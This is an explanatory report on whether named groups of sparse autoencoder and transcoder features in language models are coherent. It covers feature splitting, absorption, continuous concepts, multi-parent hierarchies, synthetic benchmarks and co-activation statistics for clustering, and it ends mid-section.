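# Whether groups of sparse features in language models are coherent, and how researchers check

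## What a group of sparse features is, and what its name claims

A group of sparse features is a set of small components of a language model's internal activity that researchers treat as one thing and give one name, such as "Texas" or "refusal". Researchers can extract millions of features from one model, and hundreds may bear on a single answer, so they often explain a model's behaviour in terms of groups. The coherence of these groups is less certain. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced a method of explanation that relies heavily on such groups. They did not try to measure the groups' coherence, and left readers to judge whether the groupings were sensible.

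### From neurons to features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It does this through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is a set of artificial neurons, processes each position separately. At any point in the stack, the model's state at one token is a long list of numbers called the activation vector. Inside the MLP, each number is the output of one neuron, so the obvious way to interpret the model is to take one neuron at a time, collect the texts that activate it most, and see what they have in common.

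The texts that activate a single neuron often have little in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. These combinations overlap, but the overlaps do little harm because only a few concepts are present in any one stretch of text.

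Bricken and colleagues also described a simpler way that mixed neurons can arise. In their example, a model has one on-off neuron and faces four equally common situations, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model's loss (its prediction error) is about 0.8. If it fires in two, the loss is about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the activation vectors of a finished model, in the hope of finding cleaner units than neurons. It rewrites each activation vector x as a weighted sum of learned directions:

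x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction and b is a constant vector. Each dᵢ is a decoder direction, the vector that feature i adds to the model's activity when the feature is active. The number fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on this token. The autoencoder computes it as max(0, wᵢ·x + cᵢ), which is never negative, using learned weights wᵢ and a learned offset cᵢ. The set of n features is the dictionary, and n is usually much larger than the number of entries in x.

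Training minimises the following loss, averaged over many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, with λ setting the strength of the penalty, so that most features stay at zero on most tokens. Neither term rewards a feature for matching a human concept, or related features for forming a coherent group. Any coherent groups come from the model, the sparsity penalty, or the person doing the grouping.

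In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) showed that the method scales to a production model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. One well-known feature responded strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, but its weaker activations also included mentions of similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Even a single feature's label can therefore fit its strong activations well and its weak ones only loosely.

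An SAE reconstructs the activity it was given, while a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so the error term compares the sum with that output. The features then stand in for the MLP's computation, and a researcher can calculate directly how strongly one feature drives a later one. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

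A transcoder is an imperfect substitute for a model's MLPs. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of a varied set of prompts. Even a perfect match would not show that the transcoder computes the answer in the same way as the model.

Recent work disputes the premise that neurons are hard to interpret. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have only one kind of job, or one kind that far outweighs the others. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.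 In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation even for InceptionV1, the image model with the most famous polysemantic neuron, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

If Shone and Dunlap are right, the case for training dictionaries is weaker. But they also found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to that fact, so researchers still have to decide which neurons belong together and on what grounds.

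### Why researchers group features

One idea often spans many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, completes with the word "during", and looked for a feature active on all twelve. Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and features appeared to get narrower as the dictionary got larger, which researchers call feature splitting. Describing the model as "getting ready to say *during*" therefore requires grouping several features.

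Researchers also group features because there are too many to interpret one by one. An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate output tokens and "error nodes", which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to capture. The weight on an edge is the activation of the earlier feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the later one. With around a hundred features active at each token, an eight-word prompt can start with around 800 active features. Ameisen and colleagues prune away the least influential nodes, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so they group nodes into supernodes, each of which gets one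 name and counts as one step of the computation.

A standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a capable model completes with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this completion in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a transcoder with 30 million features. They grouped features by hand into supernodes that include "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin", where "say" marks features that push the model towards producing a particular word or kind of word. In their diagram, "Dallas" feeds "Texas", "capital" feeds "say a capital", and both "Texas" and "say a capital" feed "say Austin". The model appears to work out the state and then its capital, while also using some shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

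This is a favourable case, because Lindsey and colleagues chose their published examples from the prompts that gave them satisfying insight, which were about a quarter of those they tried.

### Four grounds for putting features together

Researchers may group features by the similarity of their decoder directions. Two features with similar directions push the model's activations in almost the same way, so a researcher can measure the angle between every pair and use an algorithm to group the closest features. This requires only the dictionary, not any text. For attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by decoder direction and by the pattern of connections in the graph, but found that no automated method covered the range of groupings they needed.

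Co-activation is measured by counting how often two features are active on the same token or in the same stretch of text. Features that are often active together get a link, and densely linked features form a group. Deng and Jin, in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, built such networks for two small versions of Google's Gemma 3, using 16,384 transcoder features per layer and a million tokens of text. Features that are active together need not resemble each other. For example, on a page of quiz questions about American states, features for Dallas and features for the word "capital" would often be active together.

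A third option is to group features by what they do on a particular prompt. In one of their graphs, Ameisen and colleagues found three features active on the word "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. They grouped the three into one supernode because the model was forming an acronym, so only the initial D mattered, and all three features fed the same later nodes. Grouping this way can also produce supernodes with odd members. In a graph about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the supernode for Jordan included a feature that activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. Ameisen and colleagues knowingly include such features if they share something relevant to the prompt.

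Finally, a person or a language model can sort features by their written descriptions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) automates this for the small open model Gemma-2-2B, because grouping one graph by hand can take one to two hours. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini first describes each feature, using five texts that activate it and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then forms named groups from the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and makes a last pass to merge, drop and correct groups. The paper's graph for the Dallas prompt had 42 features after severe pruning, while denser graphs of other prompts had around 585. The sorting uses only text and ignores a feature's layer, its position in the prompt and its connections to other features.

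These grounds can produce different groups. A "Texas" feature and a "say Austin" feature may well be active in the same sentences, so grouping by co-activation would put them together, but they belong to different steps on the Dallas prompt.

### Three claims behind a name

A researcher who groups some features and labels the group "Texas" makes several claims at once. This report separates them into claims about coherence, scope and joint function. The division is meant to organize the evidence and does not come from any of the papers above.

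A group is coherent if its features respond to the same kind of thing or have the same kind of effect. Features in the "Texas" group are alike mainly in what activates them, while those in the "say Austin" group are alike in their effect. A feature active in sentences about live music and another active in sentences about state government could both belong to "say Austin" if both make the model more likely to say "Austin".

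A group is clean in scope if it contains all the features its name implies and no others. Supernodes are at risk of leaving features out because they come from a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues point out that different prompts may activate different subsets of the same category, so the "Texas" supernode on the Dallas prompt may contain only some of the model's Texas features. How narrow to make a group is also partly a choice. Patel and colleagues have their language model judge this relative to the prompt. On the Dallas question, for example, neighbouring Southern states might share one group while Texas has its own.

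Joint function means that the members act together as one step in the model's computation. On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues turned down the "Texas" features and turned up "California" features found on a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good direct evidence that the group as a whole carries the identity of the state, but much weaker evidence about any one member, because the researchers changed all the members at once.

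One of these claims can be true of a group while another is false. Suppose a researcher groups five features under the name "Texas" and turns them off one at a time, on a prompt where the model gives "Austin" a probability of 80%.

| Feature | Responds to | Fall in the probability of "Austin" when silenced alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | the word "Texas" | 30 points |
| B | Texas cities | 20 points |
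| C | the Texas legislature | none |
| D | Texas rivers | none |
| E | Texas college football | none |

Suppose also that silencing all five together causes a drop of 50 points, and silencing C, D and E together causes no drop. The group is coherent because every member concerns Texas, but it lacks joint function because A and B account for the whole drop on this prompt. A researcher who tested only the whole group could easily attribute the drop to all five.

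The claim about scope depends on the label's wording in a way that the other two claims do not. Suppose the dictionary also has a sixth feature, for the nineteenth-century Republic of Texas, and the group leaves it out. The five features are as alike as before, but the scope is wrong because "Texas" covers the sixth feature too. Renaming the group "present-day Texas" would fix this without changing which features are in it.

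A group can also have joint function without coherence. If C, D and E were instead features that mostly respond to tennis, tax forms and the word "synergy", but happened to be active on this prompt and add to the push towards "Austin", all five members would act together here. But the name "Texas" would be wrong for what three of them respond to in general, and a researcher who used the group to detect mentions of Texas elsewhere would get false alarms from tennis reports.

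Anthropic's interpretability team produced much of this method but has since turned partly to other work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, he wrote, it had shifted substantially towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

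## Theory and synthetic data: why groups have blurred edges

When concepts nest, overlap or vary continuously, the dictionary with the lowest training loss often differs from the one a person would draw up, and the difference carries over to any groups built from its features. Researchers study this with algebra and with synthetic data, where they choose the true concepts and so can compare the learned features with them.

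### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries tend to split broad features into narrower ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an example in Gemma-2-2B while looking for features that detect a token's first letter. One dictionary of about 16,000 features had two for the letter L, one for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and one for those starting with an upper-case "L".

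To detect such splits, they trained a simple classifier on the single best feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on, and scored each classifier by F1. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of a classifier's positives that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). They counted a split if adding one more feature raised F1 by more than 0.03. Adding a second feature clearly raised F1 for L, while extra features made little difference for N. Splits were more common in dictionaries that allowed fewer active features per token.

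Splitting does little harm to a group's coherence, since both features concern the letter L, but it makes the group's scope harder to get right. A group named "starts with L" should include both features, and the number of features to look for depends on the dictionary's size and sparsity as well as on the model.

Narrow features also cannot isolate every concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of activation vectors. A feature in a standard SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can mark out a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept's examples from all others. Requiring several features to be active together can isolate more concepts, but this also fails if an outside example lies inside the concept's convex hull, the smallest region without dents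 or holes that contains all the concept's examples. If the activation vectors for Texas surrounded one for Oklahoma, no such combination could pick out Texas alone. These theorems concern features that can be chosen freely, so they limit what splitting can achieve but do not show which features training finds.

### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues were also the first to describe a more damaging effect, which they called absorption. A general feature does not activate on some cases its description covers, and a more specific feature activates instead.

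Suppose a model represents any US state by adding a unit vector p to its activation vector, and marks Texas by also adding a unit vector t, perpendicular to p. The activation vector is then p on "Ohio" (ignoring anything specific to Ohio) and p + t on "Texas". Suppose also that training adds a penalty of one for each active feature.

A clean dictionary has one feature with direction p and another with direction t, and both are active on "Texas". An alternative dictionary keeps p but replaces t with the merged direction m = (p + t)/√2. On "Texas", m alone with strength √2 reproduces p + t exactly, so this dictionary needs one active feature instead of two. Both dictionaries need one on "Ohio". Training penalises each active feature, so it favours the second dictionary.

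The saving requires the "US state" feature not to activate on "Texas", which is easy to arrange. If the feature's input weights are p − t, its input is (p − t)·p = 1 on "Ohio" and (p − t)·(p + t) = 1 − 1 = 0 on "Texas".

| | Clean dictionary | Dictionary with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Active on "Ohio" | "US state" | "US state" |
| Active on "Texas" | "US state" and "Texas" | merged "Texas" only |
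| Cost on "Texas" | 2 | 1 |
| Cosine between the two decoder directions | 0 | 0.71 |
| Clustering by direction | separates them | joins them |
| Clustering by co-activation | joins them | separates them |

The cosine of 0.71 is p·(p + t)/√2 = 1/√2. The two features in the right-hand column therefore point in fairly similar directions, yet they are never active together. The language model is the same in both columns, but changing the dictionary reverses the result of each clustering method, and the two methods give different results in both columns.

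The result also holds for penalties that don't count features. Under the more usual penalty on strength multiplied by decoder length, the penalty for "Texas" falls from 2 to √2 (about 1.41), a smaller reduction. Chanin and colleagues proved a version in which the penalty applies to strength alone and decoder lengths are unconstrained, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1. In their proof, every intermediate degree of absorption also lowers the loss a little, so training can move towards full absorption gradually.

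They then trained a small SAE on synthetic data with four true directions in 50 dimensions. When the four appeared independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one direction could appear only with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and still recovered the other two.

In less tidy conditions, the general feature's activation fell but did not reach zero. When both concepts were present, its typical activation was 0.22 instead of 1 if its true strength varied from sample to sample, and 0.67 if the specific concept sometimes appeared without the general one. Whether two such features count as co-active may therefore depend on the threshold a researcher sets for "active".

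The clearest case in a real model is the word "short". A feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B detected tokens starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short", while a feature for that specific word did. Setting the "short" feature to zero reduced the model's ability to name the first letter far more than doing the same to any other feature. The researchers had used a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activation vectors with known labels) to find the direction for "starts with S". When they removed that component from the "short" feature's direction, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect, which showed that the feature had been carrying the information about the first letter.

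A person sorting features by description would probably leave the "short" feature out of a "starts with S" group. Clustering by direction might miss it too, because its cosine with the probe's direction was only 0.12. Most of the feature's direction represented other properties of the word. In the Texas example, the cosine was 0.71 because both parts had equal strength. If the Texas part were five times as strong as the state part, the cosine would be about 0.20.

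Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Larger and sparser SAEs had more of it. They probably undercounted it, because they included only cases where the general features were completely inactive and one specific feature clearly dominated.

Absorption also undermines a common method of finding hierarchies, looking for specific features that are active only when a general one is. In the absorbed dictionary above, "Texas" is active exactly when "US state" is not, so this rule finds no link between them. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) argue for adding a second condition based on how parent and child features contribute to the reconstruction.

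### Whether larger dictionaries sharpen the edges

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg dispute the idea that features keep fragmenting as dictionaries grow. In their theory, a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic directions. A small dictionary saves space by mixing directions that often occur together into "molecules", while a large enough one recovers both the general and the specific directions.

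They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. In one test, a single feature for the initial letter "a" in the smallest dictionary activated on 88% to 100% of the inputs beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 features, the best "a" feature still activated on every "ah" input, but on only 24% of "ab", 34% of "ap" and 39% of "as" inputs. "Ab", "ap" and "as" each had their own feature, whose direction included a sizeable part of the "a" direction, as absorption predicts.

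Detection of "a" improved again in still larger dictionaries. The dip at intermediate sizes disappeared when the researchers let smaller dictionaries use as many active features per input as the largest one, which suggests that a tight limit on active features causes much of the splitting. They also found that about 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary.

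This is hard to reconcile with the finding that larger dictionaries have more absorption. Peng and colleagues raised the number of active features per input from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew, which may explain part of the difference. They also studied vectors for whole texts, while Chanin and colleagues studied single tokens inside a language model. If the theory also applies to tokens, better settings could remove some of the blur, but the evidence from embedding models does not yet show that it applies.

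### Continuous concepts

Splitting and absorption are both described in terms of separate concepts, but years, temperatures and colours vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) collected activation vectors for such concepts from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The vectors lay along curved, low-dimensional shapes called manifolds, with similar values close together. Moving the model's activations along these manifolds, for example from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", changed its answers smoothly, so the model appears to use the manifolds.

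A dictionary made of straight directions can cover a curved shape in three ways:

| Regime | How the features cover the shape | Links between features of the same concept |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A few features span the space containing the whole shape, and the same few are used for every value | mostly positive |
| Shattering | Each feature covers its own stretch, and features for different stretches are rarely active together | strongly negative |
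| Dilution | Many features overlap, and no small set accounts for the whole shape | mixed |

The links come from an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be +1 when feature i is active and −1 when it is not. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability

P(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

Here hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The link Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j are active together more often than their overall rates and their links to other features would predict, and negative if they are active together less often than that.

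Bhalla and colleagues first tried this on synthetic data with 48 planted shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. Changing the number of active features per input moved the SAE through all three regimes. Capture was best at about four active features and worse with fewer or more. Even outside the capture regime, the links recovered the planted groups.

Five kinds of SAE trained on Llama showed mostly dilution. To represent years, most of the SAEs had some features that tracked the last digit, and so were active for every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade.

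This makes it hard to divide the features into groups. A group for the 1980s could include the decade feature, but the year 1987 also depends on a last-digit feature that it shares with 1977 and 1997. Putting that feature in only one decade's group leaves the others incomplete, and putting it in all of them makes the groups overlap. A single group for "years" avoids the problem but cannot distinguish one year from another. In a colour range, any line between, say, blue and green features is also partly arbitrary.

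The choice of similarity measure also matters. Features that cover different stretches of one shape may have very different directions and may rarely be active together, so clustering by direction or simple co-activation could put them in separate groups. Bhalla and colleagues therefore treat strong links, whether positive or negative, as evidence that features belong together. They compared five measures on colours, days and temperature. The Ising links and conditional co-activation (how often one feature is active given that another is) separated the three concepts best, while the cosine between decoder directions failed to separate them. This was a small test, with only three features per concept, which the researchers had already selected using labelled data.

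When they applied their method to a whole dictionary without labels, it found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurement. They still call grouping features after training "a workaround, not a solution", because features that cover several unrelated stretches make the links between features less clear.

### Concepts with several parents

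Many methods place features in a tree, which gives each specific feature a single, more general parent. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, trained a dictionary of 30,720 features on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and let each feature have no parent, one parent or several. Their method compares whole sets of candidate parents. It keeps a set only if the parents together explain the child's contribution better than rival sets, and if the child still adds something the parents lack.

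In the final graph, 24% of the features with any parent had more than one. One feature, for references to appellants in lawsuits, had three parents: appellate language, forms of the words "appeal" and "appellant", and terms for the parties to a case. All three parents were active in 91% of the places where the child was active. When all three were active, the child was active 99% of the time, but it was active in at most 38% of the places where any given parent was. The child's concept combines three broader ones, so a method that assigns each feature to one group would have to drop two of its links. Shen and colleagues chose this example because its vocabulary is easy to read, so it is probably clearer than most.

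Their training also adjusts the dictionary to fit the graph, so the method might create the structure it reports. The adjustment clearly adds links, since the number of features with a parent rose from 3,125 before it began to 7,091 by the end. But the share with several parents was already 25% at the start, so the adjustment does not seem to be the source of that share.

About 65% of the features in the final graph had no parent and no child. Some of these may have relatives that the method's thresholds excluded. Even so, an algorithm that puts every feature into a cluster will probably create many groups whose features have little relation to each other.

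### Real word families against random ones

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when a dictionary should represent a whole family of concepts with one shared feature. They also call this absorption, but here a general "fruit" feature replaces specific ones such as "apple" and "pear", whereas in the Texas example the general feature loses cases to a specific one.

Suppose k members of a family are active at once. Each adds a shared unit vector v plus α times a unit vector rᵢ of its own, with all these vectors at right angles, so the activation vector is kv + αΣrᵢ. With a price of λ per active feature, the dictionary has two simple options:

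- One feature per member reconstructs the vector exactly and costs λk.
- One family feature costs λ and leaves an error of α²k.

The family feature gives a loss no higher than separate member features do when λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1). If α² is 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 for two active members and about 0.33 for four. Members therefore merge at a lower λ when they differ less and when more of them are active together.

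In synthetic data, this formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings. That test compared the computed losses of the two options, so it mainly confirms the algebra. Trained SAEs are a harder test, and they switched about where predicted in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with large families, the SAEs kept a family feature alongside features for individual members.

The researchers then tested the theory on Pythia-160m, a small open model, using families of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in hierarchies. For each family, they measured how much better the dictionary's decoder directions matched the family's shared direction than its members' individual directions. The theory predicts a larger gap for families with a lower threshold.

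They chose the exact measure using 50 families, then applied it unchanged to new ones. With family size held constant, the correlation was −0.61 across 75 families at layer 6 and −0.91 across 41 families at layer 11. As a control, they replaced each family's members with words from other families. In 500 draws, the random families never matched the real result (p = 0.002, the lowest value possible with 500 draws).

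This is good evidence that real word families affect the dictionary in a way that arbitrary groups do not. However, the researchers had originally registered a different test, which used the single most active feature on each word and required a correlation of −0.6 or lower. The result was +0.41. They traced the failure to an effect of family size and devised the new measure afterwards. The fresh families largely address the concern that they tuned this measure to fit the data, but the random families did not match the real ones in word frequency or depth in the hierarchy.

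The correlation is also a trend across families, so it cannot show that any one family is a clean group. When Zhang and colleagues added a family's shared direction to the model's activity, the score for the family's name rose by the same median amount as when they added a member's direction. The effect therefore belongs to the whole family, and the test shows no boundary between the general feature and the specific ones.

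### Checking features against a known answer

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) set out to map when an SAE recovers true features and when it merges them. The synthetic data had 256 true features in 64 dimensions. Some features formed parent-child pairs, in which the child could appear only with its parent. The full plan covers 165 combinations of the share of such pairs, the sparsity penalty and the dictionary size. Plascencia ran ten of them with 20 random starts each, for 200 fits.

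None of the 200 fits achieved full recovery, in which every true feature has its own learned feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. None contained a merge, in which a learned direction lies very close to a mixture of two true ones.

The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but most of their features were far from the true ones. In a typical fit, the median cosine similarity between a true feature and its best match was between 0.47 and 0.73. The share of learned features active on a sample was 10 to 28 times the share of true features active. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing. A further 3,300 fits with a faster training method covered all 165 combinations. They also produced no recoveries or merges, although a third of these fits used dictionaries too small for full recovery.

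Theories of absorption describe the dictionary with the lowest loss, and these results suggest that training does not always reach it. They also show that a dictionary can reconstruct data extremely well when almost all its features are wrong, and grouping those features would be pointless.

Real dictionaries are probably not this bad. In Plascencia's experiment, between 23% and 48% of the learned features were active on each sample, compared with less than 0.1% in Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Plascencia also used only the simplest kind of SAE and a single random set of true directions.

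*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test. It has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, some common and some rare, with correlations between them. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which a child is active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. The researchers trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 features each, because they assumed that SAEs trained on real language models also have fewer features than the model has concepts.

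They scored each learned feature as a detector of the true feature it matched best. The best kind of SAE, the Matryoshka SAE, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Its first few features must reconstruct the activity on their own, then a larger set must do so, and so on, so general concepts tend to come first. Linear probes trained with the correct labels for the 4,096 most common true features reached an F1 of 0.974, so a simple linear detector could find information that the SAEs failed to isolate.

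Allowing more active features per sample raised recall and lowered precision. Changing this setting therefore changes which samples activate each feature, and so what any group of features covers. As in Plascencia's study, reconstruction was a poor guide to quality. The SAE with the best reconstruction, which picks its active features one after another, matched the true features poorly.

### From synthetic data to real models

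Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. Every concept in it is a straight direction, which is the assumption behind SAEs, so a method that fails there is unlikely to work in a real model. This argument is strongest for failures that also appear in language models, and the benchmark reproduces several of these, including the advantage of probes over SAEs and the trade-off between precision and recall. The argument is weaker when the synthetic setting may be harder than the real one, as in Plascencia's case.

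Synthetic data cannot show how common each problem is in a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they correlate or how deeply they nest, so researchers have to guess these settings when they generate the data. SynthSAEBench also has no curved concepts, and its trees give each feature at most one parent, so researchers cannot use it to test a grouping method on the cases that Bhalla and colleagues or Shen and colleagues describe.

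Success on synthetic data shows that a method works if its assumptions hold. Shen and colleagues planted 24 features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. Their method recovered all 24 sets of parents, while two methods that build trees recovered 8 and 10. An ordinary SAE found all 24 features with perfect reconstruction but did not show how they were related. In Gemma-2-2B the true links are unknown, so the researchers tested a sample of the links their method found on new text. They checked whether each link still held, whether the child still added something of its own, and whether a language model rated the relation as sensible. About 70% of the links passed all three checks, compared with 41% of links they found in an ordinary SAE after training it.

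## Statistical tests of clusters

Nobody knows the true concepts in a real language model, so researchers cannot check clusters against them as they can with synthetic data. Instead, they choose a measure of similarity between features, group the features with an algorithm, and test whether the result differs from what chance would produce. Nobody has to read the features or their labels, so a test can cover a whole dictionary. But the result depends heavily on the similarity measure and on what the researchers count as chance.

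### Measuring co-activation

Suppose a researcher cuts some text into 1,000 blocks and records which features are active in each. Feature A is active in 100 blocks, feature B in 80, and both in 60. Unrelated features with these totals would share about 100 × 80 / 1,000 = 8 blocks, so A and B occur together far more often than chance would predict.

The phi coefficient measures how strongly. It is ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables, so it runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for unrelated features. Let n₁₁ be the number of blocks where both are active, n₁₀ those with only A, n₀₁ those with only B, and n₀₀ those with neither. Then

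φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(a(N − a) · b(N − b))

where N is the number of blocks, and a and b are the totals for A and B. Here the four counts are 60, 40, 20 and 880, so

φ = (60 × 880 − 40 × 20) / √(100 × 900 × 80 × 920) = 52,000 / 81,388 ≈ 0.64

There are many alternatives. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, compared phi with four of them:

- Jaccard similarity divides the shared blocks by the blocks where at least one feature is active (60/120 = 0.50).
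- The Dice coefficient divides twice the shared blocks by the sum of the two totals (120/180 = 0.67).
- The overlap coefficient divides the shared blocks by the total for the rarer feature (60/80 = 0.75).
- The simple matching coefficient is the share of blocks where the features are both active or both inactive (940/1,000 = 0.94).

These measures can rank pairs of features in very different orders, as some invented cases show:

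| Pair of features, in 1,000 blocks | Phi | Jaccard | Dice | Overlap | Simple matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Two unrelated common features, each active in 800 blocks and both in 640 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| A broad feature active in 500 blocks and a narrow one active in 20 of those | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Two rare features, each active in 10 blocks and never together | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

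Phi ranks A and B highest. Jaccard and Dice give the highest score to the unrelated common features, which share many blocks only because both are active often. Overlap gives the highest score to the broad and narrow pair, and simple matching gives it to two features that are never active together.

Because phi corrects for frequency, it gives the broad and narrow pair only 0.14, although the narrow feature is never active without the broad one. A researcher who clusters by phi could therefore separate "US state" from "Texas" even in a dictionary without absorption.

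Frequency causes the same problem with neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) counted how often two neurons in Llama-3.1-8B were both among the most influential for a prediction, across ten million prompts. Neurons that matter almost everywhere would dominate the raw counts, so the researchers used a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a count is above the count expected from the neurons' separate frequencies. Other work, such as *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), uses mutual information.

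A z-score reflects how certain it is that two features are related at all, while a phi coefficient reflects how closely they are related. For A and B, the usual z-score is about 20 and phi is 0.64. With ten times as much text and the same proportions, the z-score would rise to about 64, but phi would not change.

### From pairs to clusters

Scores for pairs do not yet give clusters. One common way to get them is spectral clustering, which von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, calls one of the most popular modern clustering algorithms. *Compressive Spectral Clustering* (2016) sets out a standard version. In outline, it works like this:

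1. Put the scores in a square table A, with a row and a column for each feature. Put the row totals on the diagonal of a second table D, and compute the normalised Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix.
2. Choose the number of clusters, k, and find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every feature, and strongly linked features get similar numbers.
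3. Treat each feature's k numbers as the coordinates of a point, and rescale the points so that all lie at distance 1 from the origin.
4. Run k-means on the points. This algorithm places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments settle.

Suppose six features form two sets of three, with a score of 0.6 between features in the same set and 0.05 between features in different sets. The first eigenvector, with eigenvalue 0, has the same value for all six features. The second, with eigenvalue 0.22, has one positive value for every feature in one set and the matching negative value for every feature in the other. The points therefore fall in two places, and k-means separates the sets perfectly.

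If the researcher asks for three clusters when the features form fewer than three groups, spectral clustering will still return three. The position of the extra cut is arbitrary because the scores don't determine where it should go. The algorithm also puts every feature in exactly one cluster, even a feature that is not closely related to any other. The clusters it returns are therefore not evidence that the dictionary contains clusters.

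### Testing whether co-active features point in similar directions

Li and colleagues clustered features by co-activation alone, then tested whether the clusters also appeared in the features' decoder directions. A match would mean that the clusters reflect more than the co-activation counts used to make them.

The researchers used a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 41 features active per token. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, using at most four 256-token blocks from each, and counted two features as co-active if both exceeded a strength of 1 somewhere in the same block.

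Using such long blocks changes what co-activation means. Two features active on the same token both respond to that token or its context, while two features active in the same block may simply tend to occur in the same kind of document. Long blocks may also partly offset absorption. An absorbed "US state" feature does not activate on "Texas", but a page that mentions Texas may well mention Ohio too, so both features could be active in the same block. But block counts probably reflect types of document more than precise concepts.

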